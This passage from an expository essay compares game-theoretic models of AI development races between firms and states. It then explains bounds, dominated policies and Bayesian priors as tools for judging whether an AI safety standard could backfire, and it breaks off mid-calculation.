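The second row illustrates the 2016 paper's most surprising claim, that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other. The third row is an exception because, when enmity is only moderate, a team that can see it is well behind prefers to let a careful leader win, while a team that knows only its own capability keeps cutting corners in case the race is close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) therefore says the claim holds for a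 large fraction of parameter values. So the model's result about information is less secure than its result about enmity, even before anyone changes the model.

### Does competition lower safety?

If the teams in this model decided together, they would always choose full safety, because speed is useful only for beating a rival. Competition can therefore only make things worse. This result could depend on several of the model's assumptions, and later modellers have changed most of them.

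One assumption that might drive the 2016 model's results is that even the slightest lead guarantees a win, which gives a close competitor an extreme reason to cut corners. In a draft paper, Emery and colleagues replaced this with a chance of winning that rises gradually with the lead. The decisiveness of the race is how steeply that chance rises, and the 2016 model is the limiting case of infinite decisiveness. Teams cut fewer corners in less decisive races, but they still cut some, and more enmity still makes the race riskier. Emery and colleagues also let the loser's system contribute to the danger, which raises the risk further, partly because losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the other.

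The agreement might also come from assuming that competitors each choose only once, and at the same time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft paper on races between states, instead models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy it, choosing between a more capable version and a safer one. Most parameters in this model can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, but greater enmity always raises it where it has an effect.

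The closeness of the race has a less consistent effect. In the 2016 model with full information, a smaller gap is always more dangerous. But Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the state that is behind can still win by cutting corners, that state gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by deploying a more dangerous version. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce the risk.

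A third suspicion is that the result needs unusually calculating players. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled teams that imitate whichever strategies earned the most. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper on technology races and cooperation, criticises this approach for leaving out strategic choice, but that omission makes it useful for checking whether the result depends on such choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets out the game. In every round, a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them, and ignoring them is faster but risks a disaster.

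Suppose that unsafe teams move $v$ times as fast and lose everything with probability $p$, and that the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe teams share the prize, while two unsafe teams reach it $v$ times sooner but keep it only with probability $1-p$, so the pair does better by being safe if $p > 1 - 1/v$. If teams imitate whichever strategy earns more, the risk must be higher for safety to spread. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, so safe teams earn more on average only if $p > 1 - 1/(3v)$. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When $p$ is between these values, unsafe development spreads even though all the teams would be better off if they were all safe.

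So the claim that rivals choose less safety than they would choose together holds under all three changes. The claim that more rivals mean less safety holds in some models but not in others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. But *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that each additional one makes the race less reckless. Polborn worked on both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival schools.

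In the 2016 model, adding a team can raise or lower the chance of disaster. If two teams with enmity of 0.1 know only their own capabilities, and $\mu$ is 1, the chance of disaster is 39 percent. With three teams it is 37.5 percent, because the best of three random capabilities tends to be higher than the best of two, and a more capable winner can take more precautions. When enmity is higher, the extra competitive pressure from a third team outweighs this advantage.

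More resources per firm also have no consistent effect on the risk of catastrophe. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they always speed up the arrival of AGI, but they can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. Extra resources may make development safer in markets with fewer firms, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A regulator who wanted to restrict computing power would need to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical level.

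Even the surviving claim needs a clear comparison. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage growth in its profit from advancing exceeds the hazard rate. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it mistakenly thought its rival was about to stop.

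For some profit functions, two competing firms stop advancing at the same hazard as a monopolist. Suppose each firm's profit is $e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$, where $A$ is its own capability and $B$ its rival's. Advancing raises a firm's profit at the rate $\alpha$ whatever its rival has built, so the competitors stop when the hazard reaches $\alpha$, as a monopolist would. If they agreed to stop together, they would also take into account that each firm's progress reduces the other's profit at the rate $\beta$, and they would stop earlier, at a hazard of $\alpha - \beta$. Competition in this case is less safe than an agreement but no less safe than a monopoly, so an argument for restraint among several laboratories is not necessarily an argument for having fewer of them.

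### Does knowing a rival's progress help?

Emery and colleagues built their model to test the 2016 finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. The finding holds in their model when the race is very decisive, but is often reversed when the race is moderately decisive. In both cases, publishing capabilities makes teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but race to the bottom if they discover they are close. A slight lead brings a smaller reward in a less decisive race, so the first effect outweighs the second for most pairs of teams.

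This is a good example of what Schupbach had in mind. Emery and colleagues kept the safety trade-off and the random capabilities but changed how the race chooses a winner, so we can see what the original result depended on. Ten more models with infinite decisiveness would only have reproduced that result.

Information can also mean whether a firm can see what its rival is doing during the race. In the 2016 model, teams cannot react to each other because they all choose at once. In *Racing to Ruin*, reactions make stopping possible, because a firm that stops at the upper limit knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh find that if news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

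Faster detection isn't always better even here. When each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and trust is at an intermediate level, initial increases in detection speed reduce what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop. That can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. The equilibrium returns once detection becomes fast enough.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms can speed up and slow down again, and Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing (both firms advancing no faster than safety research) remains an equilibrium only if the delay before deployment is short, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard and the profit and discount figures from one of their examples,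 raising the hazard rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay at which pacing remains an equilibrium about seven times longer.

These results are compatible with the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman identified. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's analyses of delay, the two firms start level, so neither can make the harmful discovery that its rival is unexpectedly close. A leaderboard of capabilities mainly shows each laboratory's position, while inspecting training runs can show whether a laboratory has kept a promise to slow down. Gan's idealised open source goes further, because every laboratory publishes its findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and the race slows to the coordinated pace. All of these policies count as "transparency", and no prediction about it recurs across the models.

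### Can restraint be an equilibrium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once between racing and a moratorium. Its key parameter, $C$, is how bad a loss of control would be relative to the value of a safe win. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for $C$. Above about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Both states therefore race below the lower threshold and pause above the upper one. Between the thresholds, either outcome is an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds of winning by less.

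These are the same three regions that Fudenberg and Koh found with firms that adjust their speed continuously. With the exponential profits described earlier, and safety research advancing at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed, the boundaries are

$$(1-g)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha.$$

These boundaries apply to an average of the hazards a firm would face while racing. If $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, racing is the only equilibrium when this average is below 0.5, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is above 1. Between the boundaries, a firm cannot bring about restraint by slowing down unilaterally. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns more by continuing to race (0.3448) than by pacing until the rival catches up (0.3396).

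This agreement is more informative than most because the two models differ in timing, in the choices available and in what happens after a pause. It rules out the possibility that the middle region exists only because players can choose only between stopping and going. But the boundaries are in different units and depend on different parameters, so the models agree on the pattern but do not provide a shared estimate of where the industry is.

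The imitation game of Han, Pereira and colleagues lacks the third region, where restraint is the only equilibrium. In that game, two safe teams are in equilibrium if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2v)$, which is 67 percent when unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast. Two unsafe teams are also in equilibrium, however large the risk, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize and so gains nothing by being careful. Racing stops being an equilibrium only if catastrophe is worse than losing. That is true in the moratorium model, where $C$ can be large, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm that is behind still earns profits that a disaster would end. A result about whether states or firms would ever stop unilaterally therefore depends on how bad they think losing is compared with a catastrophe.

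The models agree less on whether one player's restraint spreads to others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower causes its rivals to slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. In Gan's model, laboratories slow only part of the way in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI then brings a loss on average, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe.

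The table sets out the main comparison. A dash marks a question that the model was not used to answer above.

| Model | Who chooses what | Does competition lower safety? | What does seeing a rival's progress do? | Can restraint be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose safety once | Yes, more so with enmity | Usually raises risk | Yes, with a large enough lead |
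| Han, Pereira and colleagues | Teams imitate success | Yes, at intermediate risk | – | Yes, at high risk |
| Emery and colleagues | Two players choose safety once; luck matters | Yes | Raises risk only in decisive races | Partly, if far apart |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states deploy or wait | Yes, through enmity | – | Yes, for a laggard with moderate enmity |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources | Yes, with more firms | – | Commitment can help |
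| *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms stop for good | Yes, compared with an agreement | Seeing a stop usually helps | Yes |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms vary their speed | Yes, at intermediate hazard | Helps sustain pacing | Yes, unless hazard is low |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Two states race or pause once | Yes, unless catastrophe is costly enough | – | Yes, if catastrophe is costly enough |

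### What all the models assume

The eight rows are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Emery and colleagues' model contains the 2016 model as a special case, and the moratorium paper borrows its safety trade-off. Robert Trager worked on two of the others, and Fudenberg and Koh wrote two. Orzack and Sober's warning applies to the many features these models share.

All eight models assume that safety work slows development. This is plausible for a laboratory that delays a release to run more tests, but less so where safety work also makes a product more reliable or, as in the backfiring model, more valuable to customers. If the safer system were also the more capable one, a race model might have no race to the bottom. None of the eight includes this possibility, so we can't learn from their agreement how much the central result depends on the assumption.

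The models also assume that players respond to the true danger. In most of them, the players know how their actions affect the risk. In the imitation game, the true danger still shapes behaviour because teams learn from payoffs that already include the disasters. Real laboratories have no such record to learn from. If laboratories disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one may keep racing in conditions where the models predict that everyone would stop. The moratorium paper lists differing beliefs as a possible extension. Polborn finds that the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity is an equilibrium. That result concerns how much players value the prize, but it suggests that including differing beliefs would affect the predictions.

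In these models, each laboratory or state is also a single actor, with no divided board, elections or staff who might resign. Most of the models leave out customers too, although in the game used by Han, Pereira and colleagues, a team caught ignoring safety can lose its sales.

Weisberg's approach would turn the surviving result into a conditional statement that if being ahead is rewarded and safety slows development, rivals will tend to choose less safety than they would if they decided together. The models support that statement fairly well, but evidence that its conditions hold has to come from elsewhere, and some exists. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to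 reach. Executives in the middle region would say this, though it is also convenient for the head of a racing company to say. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a different kind of check, a controlled experiment in which people tended to take more risks when they fell behind.

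## Bounds instead of estimates

A regulator who accepts the backfiring model still needs numbers to tell whether a particular standard is dangerously weak. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since the 1990s that someone in this position should work out which values are consistent with the data and with defensible assumptions, instead of looking for a single best estimate. The answer is usually a range, and any advice should hold across all of it.

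Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, contrasts this approach with two common practices among economists. Some build a full model of behaviour and make assumptions strong enough to produce one exact answer, which is only as believable as those assumptions. Others replace the policymaker's question with one they can answer exactly. For example, they estimate how a programme affected the people who joined because of a particular rule, when the policymaker wanted to know its effect on everybody. He thinks the second group "sacrifice relevance for certitude".

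### Gaps that more data cannot close

Suppose a regulator asks AI deployers whether they test their products for safety. Sixty percent reply, and half of those say yes. The share of all deployers that test depends on the 40 percent that did not reply. If none of them test, the share is 30 percent, and if all of them do, it is 70 percent. Asking ten times as many firms, with the same reply rate, would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

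The general case is just as simple. Let the outcome be any number between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the share of outcomes that nobody observes. The overall mean $\mu$ combines the mean of the observed outcomes, $\mu_o$, and the mean of the unobserved ones, $\mu_u$:

$$\mu = (1-m)\mu_o + m\mu_u.$$

The data give $m$ and $\mu_o$ but nothing about $\mu_u$, except that it must be between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

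$$(1-m)\mu_o \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; (1-m)\mu_o + m.$$

The width of this interval is $m$, however large the sample. Deriving such a range is called partial identification.

The range can be almost useless. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski 2025, revised May 2026) gives the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current kinds of AI systems will do better than people at problems like this, because the missing information is not in the data.

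For policies, the unobserved outcomes are mostly counterfactual. Suppose a share $p$ of jurisdictions require safety tests and the rest do not, and we score the result in each from 0 to 1. We cannot observe how the first group would have done without the rule, or how the second would have done with it. The average score if every jurisdiction had the rule therefore lies in an interval of width $1-p$, and the average if none had it lies in one of width $p$. The effect of the rule is the difference between these averages, so its interval has width 1. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But the remaining interval always includes zero, so no amount of such data can show whether the rule helps or harms unless we assume something about the missing outcomes.

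### Narrowing the range

Researchers usually assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. In the survey, this would mean that half of the firms that did not reply test their products, and the interval would shrink to a single value, 50 percent. The assumption is reasonable in an ideal experiment, which assigns treatments at random, but much less so in the survey, because firms that do no testing have an obvious reason not to reply.

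The more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting an exact answer that depends on an assumption few people have reason to believe.

An analyst can narrow the bounds without assuming enough to get a single estimate, for example by assuming only that the unobserved mean differs from the observed mean by at most $d$. As long as this keeps $\mu_u$ between 0 and 1, the overall mean must lie between $\mu_o - md$ and $\mu_o + md$. If silent deployers differ from the others by at most 10 percentage points, between 46 and 54 percent of all deployers test their products. The same kind of assumption is less useful for the poll. If non-respondents differed from respondents by at most 5 points, Trump's support was between 49.5 and 59.3 percent, so we still couldn't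 say whether he had a majority.

The analyst has to defend $d$, and past data help only if conditions have stayed similar. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 state polls from 1998 to 2014 as a possible guide, but its relevance to a later election depends on how much the electorate and polling have changed. They suggest following up non-respondents and comparing polls with election results.

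*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) explains how Manski and the economist John Pepper used limits of this kind to study how American laws on capital punishment and carrying handguns affect crime. Their method would also suit an AI law. Suppose a state adopts one and reported incidents fall from 10 to 7 per thousand systems, while in a neighbouring state without the law they fall from 8 to 6. If incidents would have stayed at 10 without the law, it prevented 3 per thousand. If they would have matched the neighbour's 6, the law added 1. If they would have fallen by 2, as the neighbour's did, the law prevented 1. Each calculation assumes that two quantities are exactly equal, and nobody has much reason to believe that they are.

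An analyst can replace the equalities with limits by assuming that, without the law, the rate would have been within 2 of the previous year's (between 8 and 12) and within 3 of the neighbour's (between 3 and 9). Both limits hold only between 8 and 9, which means that the law prevented between 1 and 2 incidents per thousand systems. If the analyst instead assumed that the two states could differ by only 1, the rate would have to be between 5 and 7. That is incompatible with the first limit, so at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong. Ranges can therefore reveal that assumptions contradict each other, where three separate point estimates would only have shown that the results differ.

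### An interval for the backfiring model

To apply the same idea to a policy model, the analyst writes down a range for each parameter and the source of that range, solves the model for every combination of values, and reports only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

The backfiring band for deployer-only standards is half as wide as the developer's contribution to unregulated safety. The band's lower edge, as a fraction of the unregulated level, therefore depends on the developer's share of revenue, $\delta$, and the developer's cost of safety work divided by the deployer's, $\kappa$. Suppose $\delta$ is between 0.2 and 0.5 and $\kappa$ is between 0.5 and 2. These ranges are illustrative, because nobody has measured either parameter for a real market.

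The lower edge falls steadily as $\delta$ increases and rises steadily as $\kappa$ increases, so its extreme values are at the corners of the ranges. In the last two columns of the table, revenue per unit of safety and the deployer's cost parameter are both 1.

| Developer's revenue share $\delta$ | Cost ratio $\kappa$ | Lower edge, relative to unregulated level | Unregulated level | Backfiring band |
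|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.600 | 0.500 to 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 94% | 0.450 | 0.425 to 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.750 | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 83% | 0.375 | 0.313 to 0.375 |

Within these ranges, a deployer-only standard never backfires if it is set below about 67 percent of the unregulated level, and always backfires if it is set between about 94 and 100 percent. Between 67 and 94 percent, the result depends on the combination of parameter values, so the analyst has to leave the question open.

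Checking the corners of the parameter ranges is enough here only because the edge moves in one direction as each parameter increases. The band's width can rise and then fall. With equal costs, the band is wider when $\delta$ is 0.9 than when it is 0.5 or 0.99, so checking only those two endpoints would miss the worst case.

Converting the open region into a probability requires a prior over $\delta$ and $\kappa$, and the result depends on which prior we choose. If every value of $\delta$ and $\kappa$ in the ranges is equally likely, a standard at 80 percent of the unregulated level has a 24 percent chance of backfiring. If we instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of $\kappa$, so that the developer's costs are as likely to be below the deployer's as above them, the chance is 35 percent. Dominitz and Manski object to priors of this kind because researchers commonly have "little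 credible basis" for choosing one.

An assumption about how the parameters are related would help more here than a prior. The edge is 83 percent in both the first and last rows of the table. If developers with relatively high costs also negotiated a larger share of revenue, so that $\delta$ and $\kappa$ rose together from the first row to the last, the edge would stay close to 83 percent and the open region would nearly disappear. There is no evidence of this relationship, but a regulator could look for it in contracts and accounts.

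These percentages are useful only to someone who knows the unregulated level, and a bill has to state its standard in absolute terms. The table shows that the unregulated level could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.75, even when revenue and the deployer's cost are known exactly. The bands in the third and fourth rows do not overlap, so no absolute standard backfires for all parameter values in the ranges. Standards below about 0.31 never backfire, nor do those of 0.75 or more, but those in between may or may not. Measuring the safety of products before the law takes effect would restore the sharper prediction, but only if the measurement was accurate to within about 3 percent either way.

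### Discarding dominated policies

An analyst can sometimes reject a policy without knowing exactly what it would do. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every combination of parameter values that the analyst considers possible, and better for at least one. Dominitz and Manski report that researchers essentially agree on discarding dominated options, however they would choose among the rest.

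In the model, a deployer-only standard below the unregulated level either changes nothing or makes the product less safe. A standard at 80 percent of that level is in the open region, but a regulator who cares only about safety can drop it without learning $\delta$ or $\kappa$, because having no rule dominates it.

Uncertainty about the unregulated level makes the comparison harder. With the values for revenue and deployer cost in the last two columns, a standard of 0.55 would lower safety from 0.6 in the first row but raise it from 0.375 in the last, so neither that standard nor having no rule dominates. A standard of 0.75 dominates both having no rule and every lower deployer-only standard, because it is at least as high as the unregulated level in every case and both firms would still find the product worth selling.

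This conclusion depends on knowing the revenue and on counting only safety, since a regulator who also counted the firms' costs might prefer a lower standard. If revenue per unit of safety could be anything from 1 to 2, there is no longer a dominant standard. The unregulated level could then be as high as 1.5, and a standard that high would guard against backfiring in every case. But if revenue was actually 1, the developer's share was a half and its costs were twice the deployer's, the developer would make a loss and withdraw.

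An analyst who sets the range of parameter values too narrow discards policies that might have been the best, and one who sets it too wide keeps policies that should have been ruled out. When several policies remain, the regulator needs a further rule to choose among them. Manski favours minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice.

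### Where the ranges come from

Some bounds come from logic alone. A share of revenue is between 0 and 1, and so is the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can dispute these bounds, but they are often too wide to be very useful.

Company accounts can narrow the bounds on a model's parameters. A firm's spending on safety can't exceed its total spending, which over several years can't exceed what it earns, borrows and raises from investors. Its accounts might therefore give an upper limit on the cost of safety work, even if the firm never reports that cost separately.

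Contracts are an even better source for the revenue share. If a regulator read them and found that developers receive 20 percent, the open region in the example would shrink to standards between 83 and 94 percent of the unregulated level. But a range based on old contracts would have to allow for the firms renegotiating once they learn of the law.

Physical limits matter more for race models. The chips and electricity available to a laboratory limit how much computation it can do in a month, and so how fast it can advance by using more computation. These limits are less informative about progress from better algorithms.

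A modeller may have to infer compliance costs from analogous industries, such as aviation or medicine. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, study the same difficulty with experiments on microcredit, small loans to poor households. They use trials in six countries to predict the effect of loans on household revenue in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis includes nine terms for differences in lending conditions. Interviewing more households in the same six countries would make each country's result more precise without adding a comparison.

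A simplified version of this reasoning works for industries. Suppose a safety rule raised costs by 3 percent in an industry with neither of two relevant features, and by 4.2 percent in an industry with both. If the effects of the features add up, together they account for 1.2 percentage points, but we can't tell how much is due to each. If AI has only the first feature, its costs could therefore change by any amount. But if we assume that neither feature can change the increase by more than 1 point in either direction, the first must add between 0.2 and 1 point, so AI's costs would rise by 3.2 to 4 percent. A limit of half a point would contradict the evidence, because the two features together could then add at most 1 point.

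Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding restrictions one at a time and reporting how the range changes at each step. Readers can then see which restriction produced the conclusion and decide whether to accept that restriction. The bounds still require the effects to be additive, and a modeller who borrows costs from aviation would have to defend that assumption too.

When none of these sources is available, the analyst can ask experts. A review of the statistical literature, *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), advises consulting them before analyzing the data, so that nobody can adjust the range to get a preferred result. It considers this suitable for mild departures from a standard assumption, but recommends trying every possible value when the departures are severe.

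### When the range is too wide

Critics can fairly object that a range that reflects the real uncertainty will often be too wide to support any decision, and that narrowing it brings back the guesswork the method was supposed to remove. For example, logic limits the chance of catastrophe only to between 0 and 1. If the hazard is equally unrestricted, all three regions of the race models (only racing, either outcome, only restraint) remain possible. Gan's minimum chance of catastrophe for a race at the assumed speed raises the lower limit only for a reader who accepts both the model and the speed.

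In *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help* (1985), the economist Edward Leamer argued that researchers should vary their assumptions systematically and trust a conclusion only if the range of assumptions was "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting range of conclusions "narrow enough to be useful". He had earlier tried this approach on 1950 data about capital punishment and murder in American states. Researchers could find a strong deterrent effect or none in the same data, depending on their starting assumptions.

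One half of the backfiring verdict holds up much better than the other on Leamer's test. If we let $\delta$ and $\kappa$ take any positive values, with $\delta$ below 1, the level below which standards never backfire drops only from 67 to about 58 percent of the unregulated level, so that conclusion hardly depends on the ranges. The claim that standards above 94 percent always backfire depends on them heavily. A developer with 5 percent of the revenue and twice the deployer's costs supplies less than 3 percent of the safety, which would raise the 94 percent threshold to almost 99 percent. Anyone who relies on this claim has to defend the lower limit on $\delta$ and the upper limit on $\kappa$.

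Manski replies that a wide interval accurately reflects how little the evidence establishes, and that narrowing it on paper adds no knowledge. He acknowledges that many scientists still hold to point estimates. Dominitz and Manski also reject the opposite extreme, calling it nihilism to keep possibilities that credible information rules out. They recommend starting with weak assumptions and strengthening them gradually to see what each step gains. If two advisers disagree about a standard, this process at least shows them which limit they disagree about.

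That is a good answer to someone who wants false precision, but it is less help to a regulator who must decide where to set the limits. Dominitz and Manski concede that advice to use a "credible" range is still vague, because "credible" is itself vague. The answer also works better for the revenue share, where the advisers could use contracts to settle a disagreement, than for the chance of catastrophe, where they may know exactly where they disagree and have no way to resolve it.

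Dominitz and Manski (2026) call the sharp division between possible and impossible values "too rigid". They propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so that a value that seems unlikely can count for less without being excluded. They would also allow for a possibility that nobody has listed. When Manski and two colleagues earlier compared climate policies under six climate models, they assumed that one of the six was correct. Dominitz and Manski now say that assumption is unjustified. An analyst could instead put limits on how much better or worse each policy might do if every listed model were wrong. The same problem arises with AI, since ranges for $\delta$ and $\kappa$ don't correct a mistake in the backfiring model's equations.

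Degrees of membership need not add up to 1, so they are not formally probabilities, and with minimax regret they can lead to different choices. But suppose a regulator multiplies a policy's benefit in each possible case by that case's degree of membership, and picks the policy with the highest total. If the degrees have a finite sum, dividing each by that sum turns them into probabilities, so the regulator makes the same choice as someone who started with those probabilities as a prior.

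## Probabilities from judgement

Bounds can leave a regulator with two policies, each better than the other for some parameter values, and the regulator still has to choose. Bayesians argue that any such choice already puts some weight on each possibility, and that the regulator should state these weights openly as probabilities.

Suppose a legislature can either pass a deployer-only standard of 0.55 or do nothing. In the backfiring model, let the two firms share revenue equally, and set revenue per unit of safety and the deployer's cost parameter to 1. The unknown parameter is $\kappa$, the developer's cost of safety work divided by the deployer's. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.75 to 0.55. If $\kappa$ is 2, the rule raises it from 0.375 to 0.55. If these are the only two cases, a legislator who votes for the rule to maximize expected safety is treating the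 second as at least 53 percent likely. Someone who votes the same way but claims to have no opinion about $\kappa$ gets the same result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay in the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, makes the general point that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen.

This doesn't prove that the legislator believes the 53 percent figure, since she may only have wanted to avoid the worst case. Writing a probability down also doesn't give it a better basis, so Manski's objection to priors still applies. But colleagues can then ask where the number came from and revise it in light of evidence.

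Bayes' rule determines how much a probability should change in response to new evidence. Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer's costs are high, and another thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They then obtain engineering records that are three times as likely if costs are high as if they are low. Each adviser multiplies the odds by three, so the first goes from 50 to 75 percent and the second from 20 to 43 percent. Their estimates are no closer than before, but three independent records of this strength in total would bring them to 96 and 87 percent. Few such records exist for the chance of a first catastrophe, so the advisers' estimates of it may stay far apart.

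### Eliciting a prior

When data are scarce, an analyst can build a prior by questioning people who know the subject, which is called expert elicitation. The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that somebody could in principle check the answer. "The cost of safety" is too vague, but "the developer's cost of a given safety improvement, divided by the deployer's cost of the same improvement" might be precise enough. Each expert then gives a median, a low value that the truth has, say, a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The analyst fits a distribution to these answers and shows the expert what else it implies, because people often revise their answers when they see these implications.

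In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median forecasts give a 25 percent chance that it will have done so by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

To combine several experts' judgements, the analyst can average their distributions or use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024. It also warns that answers to expert surveys can depend on the wording of a question (framing effects), on who agreed to take part (selection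 bias) and on any number the experts have already heard (anchoring). Questioning the same panel repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, shows how individuals change their minds but can't correct for selection bias.

### Simulating the model

A Monte Carlo simulation turns priors on a model's inputs into a probability for its outcome. Take again the deployer-only standard at 80 percent of the unregulated safety level, with the developer's revenue share $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 2. From the lower edge of the backfiring band in the model of Laufer and colleagues, this standard makes the product less safe when

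$$\kappa < \frac{1.5\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The computer draws a value of $\delta$ and a value of $\kappa$ at random and checks the inequality. If it draws 0.3 and 1.2, the right-hand side is 0.64 and the standard has no effect. If it draws 0.45 and 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.23 and the standard backfires. After 10,000 draws, the share of draws in which the standard backfires estimates the probability, with a typical random error of about 0.4 percentage points. If every value in each range is equally likely, the result is the 24 percent given earlier.

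Drawing the two parameters separately assumes that they are independent. The standard would never backfire if $\kappa$ rose linearly from 0.5 to 2 as $\delta$ rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but it would backfire a third of the time if $\kappa$ fell linearly from 2 to 0.5 over the same range. Eliciting each parameter separately does not capture this kind of dependence.

### What it is worth to learn a parameter

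A prior also lets a regulator calculate whether to pay for research before deciding. In the earlier example of a bill with a standard of 0.55, if the two values of $\kappa$ are equally likely, safety is 0.55 with the bill and averages 0.5625 without it, so the legislature should reject the bill. If the legislature could learn $\kappa$ first, it would reject the bill when $\kappa$ is 0.5 and pass it when $\kappa$ is 2, and average safety would be 0.65. Learning $\kappa$ would therefore raise average safety by 0.0875, which is the most that a study of the two firms' costs could add.

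A legislature that was already 90 percent sure that $\kappa$ is 2 would gain only 0.02 from the study, because it would pass the rule without the study and the result would rarely change that decision. Since having no rule dominates the standard at 80 percent of the unregulated level, learning $\kappa$ cannot change the choice between them, and a regulator who counts only safety should not pay to learn it.

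### How the answer depends on the prior

Treating all values of a ratio as equally likely gives a result that depends on which quantity is divided by the other. If the analyst knows only that $\kappa$ is between 0.5 and 2, it seems natural to treat all values in that range as equally likely. Another analyst could divide the deployer's cost by the developer's and treat all values of $1/\kappa$ as equally likely. This gives a different result, even though $1/\kappa$ has the same range.

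Write $F(x)$ for the prior probability that $\kappa$ is below $x$. The inequality can hold only when $\delta$ is above 0.25, so the chance that the standard backfires is

$$P = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_{0.25}^{0.5} F\!\left(\frac{1.5\,\delta}{1-\delta}\right)d\delta.$$

Working out the integral for three priors gives these results:

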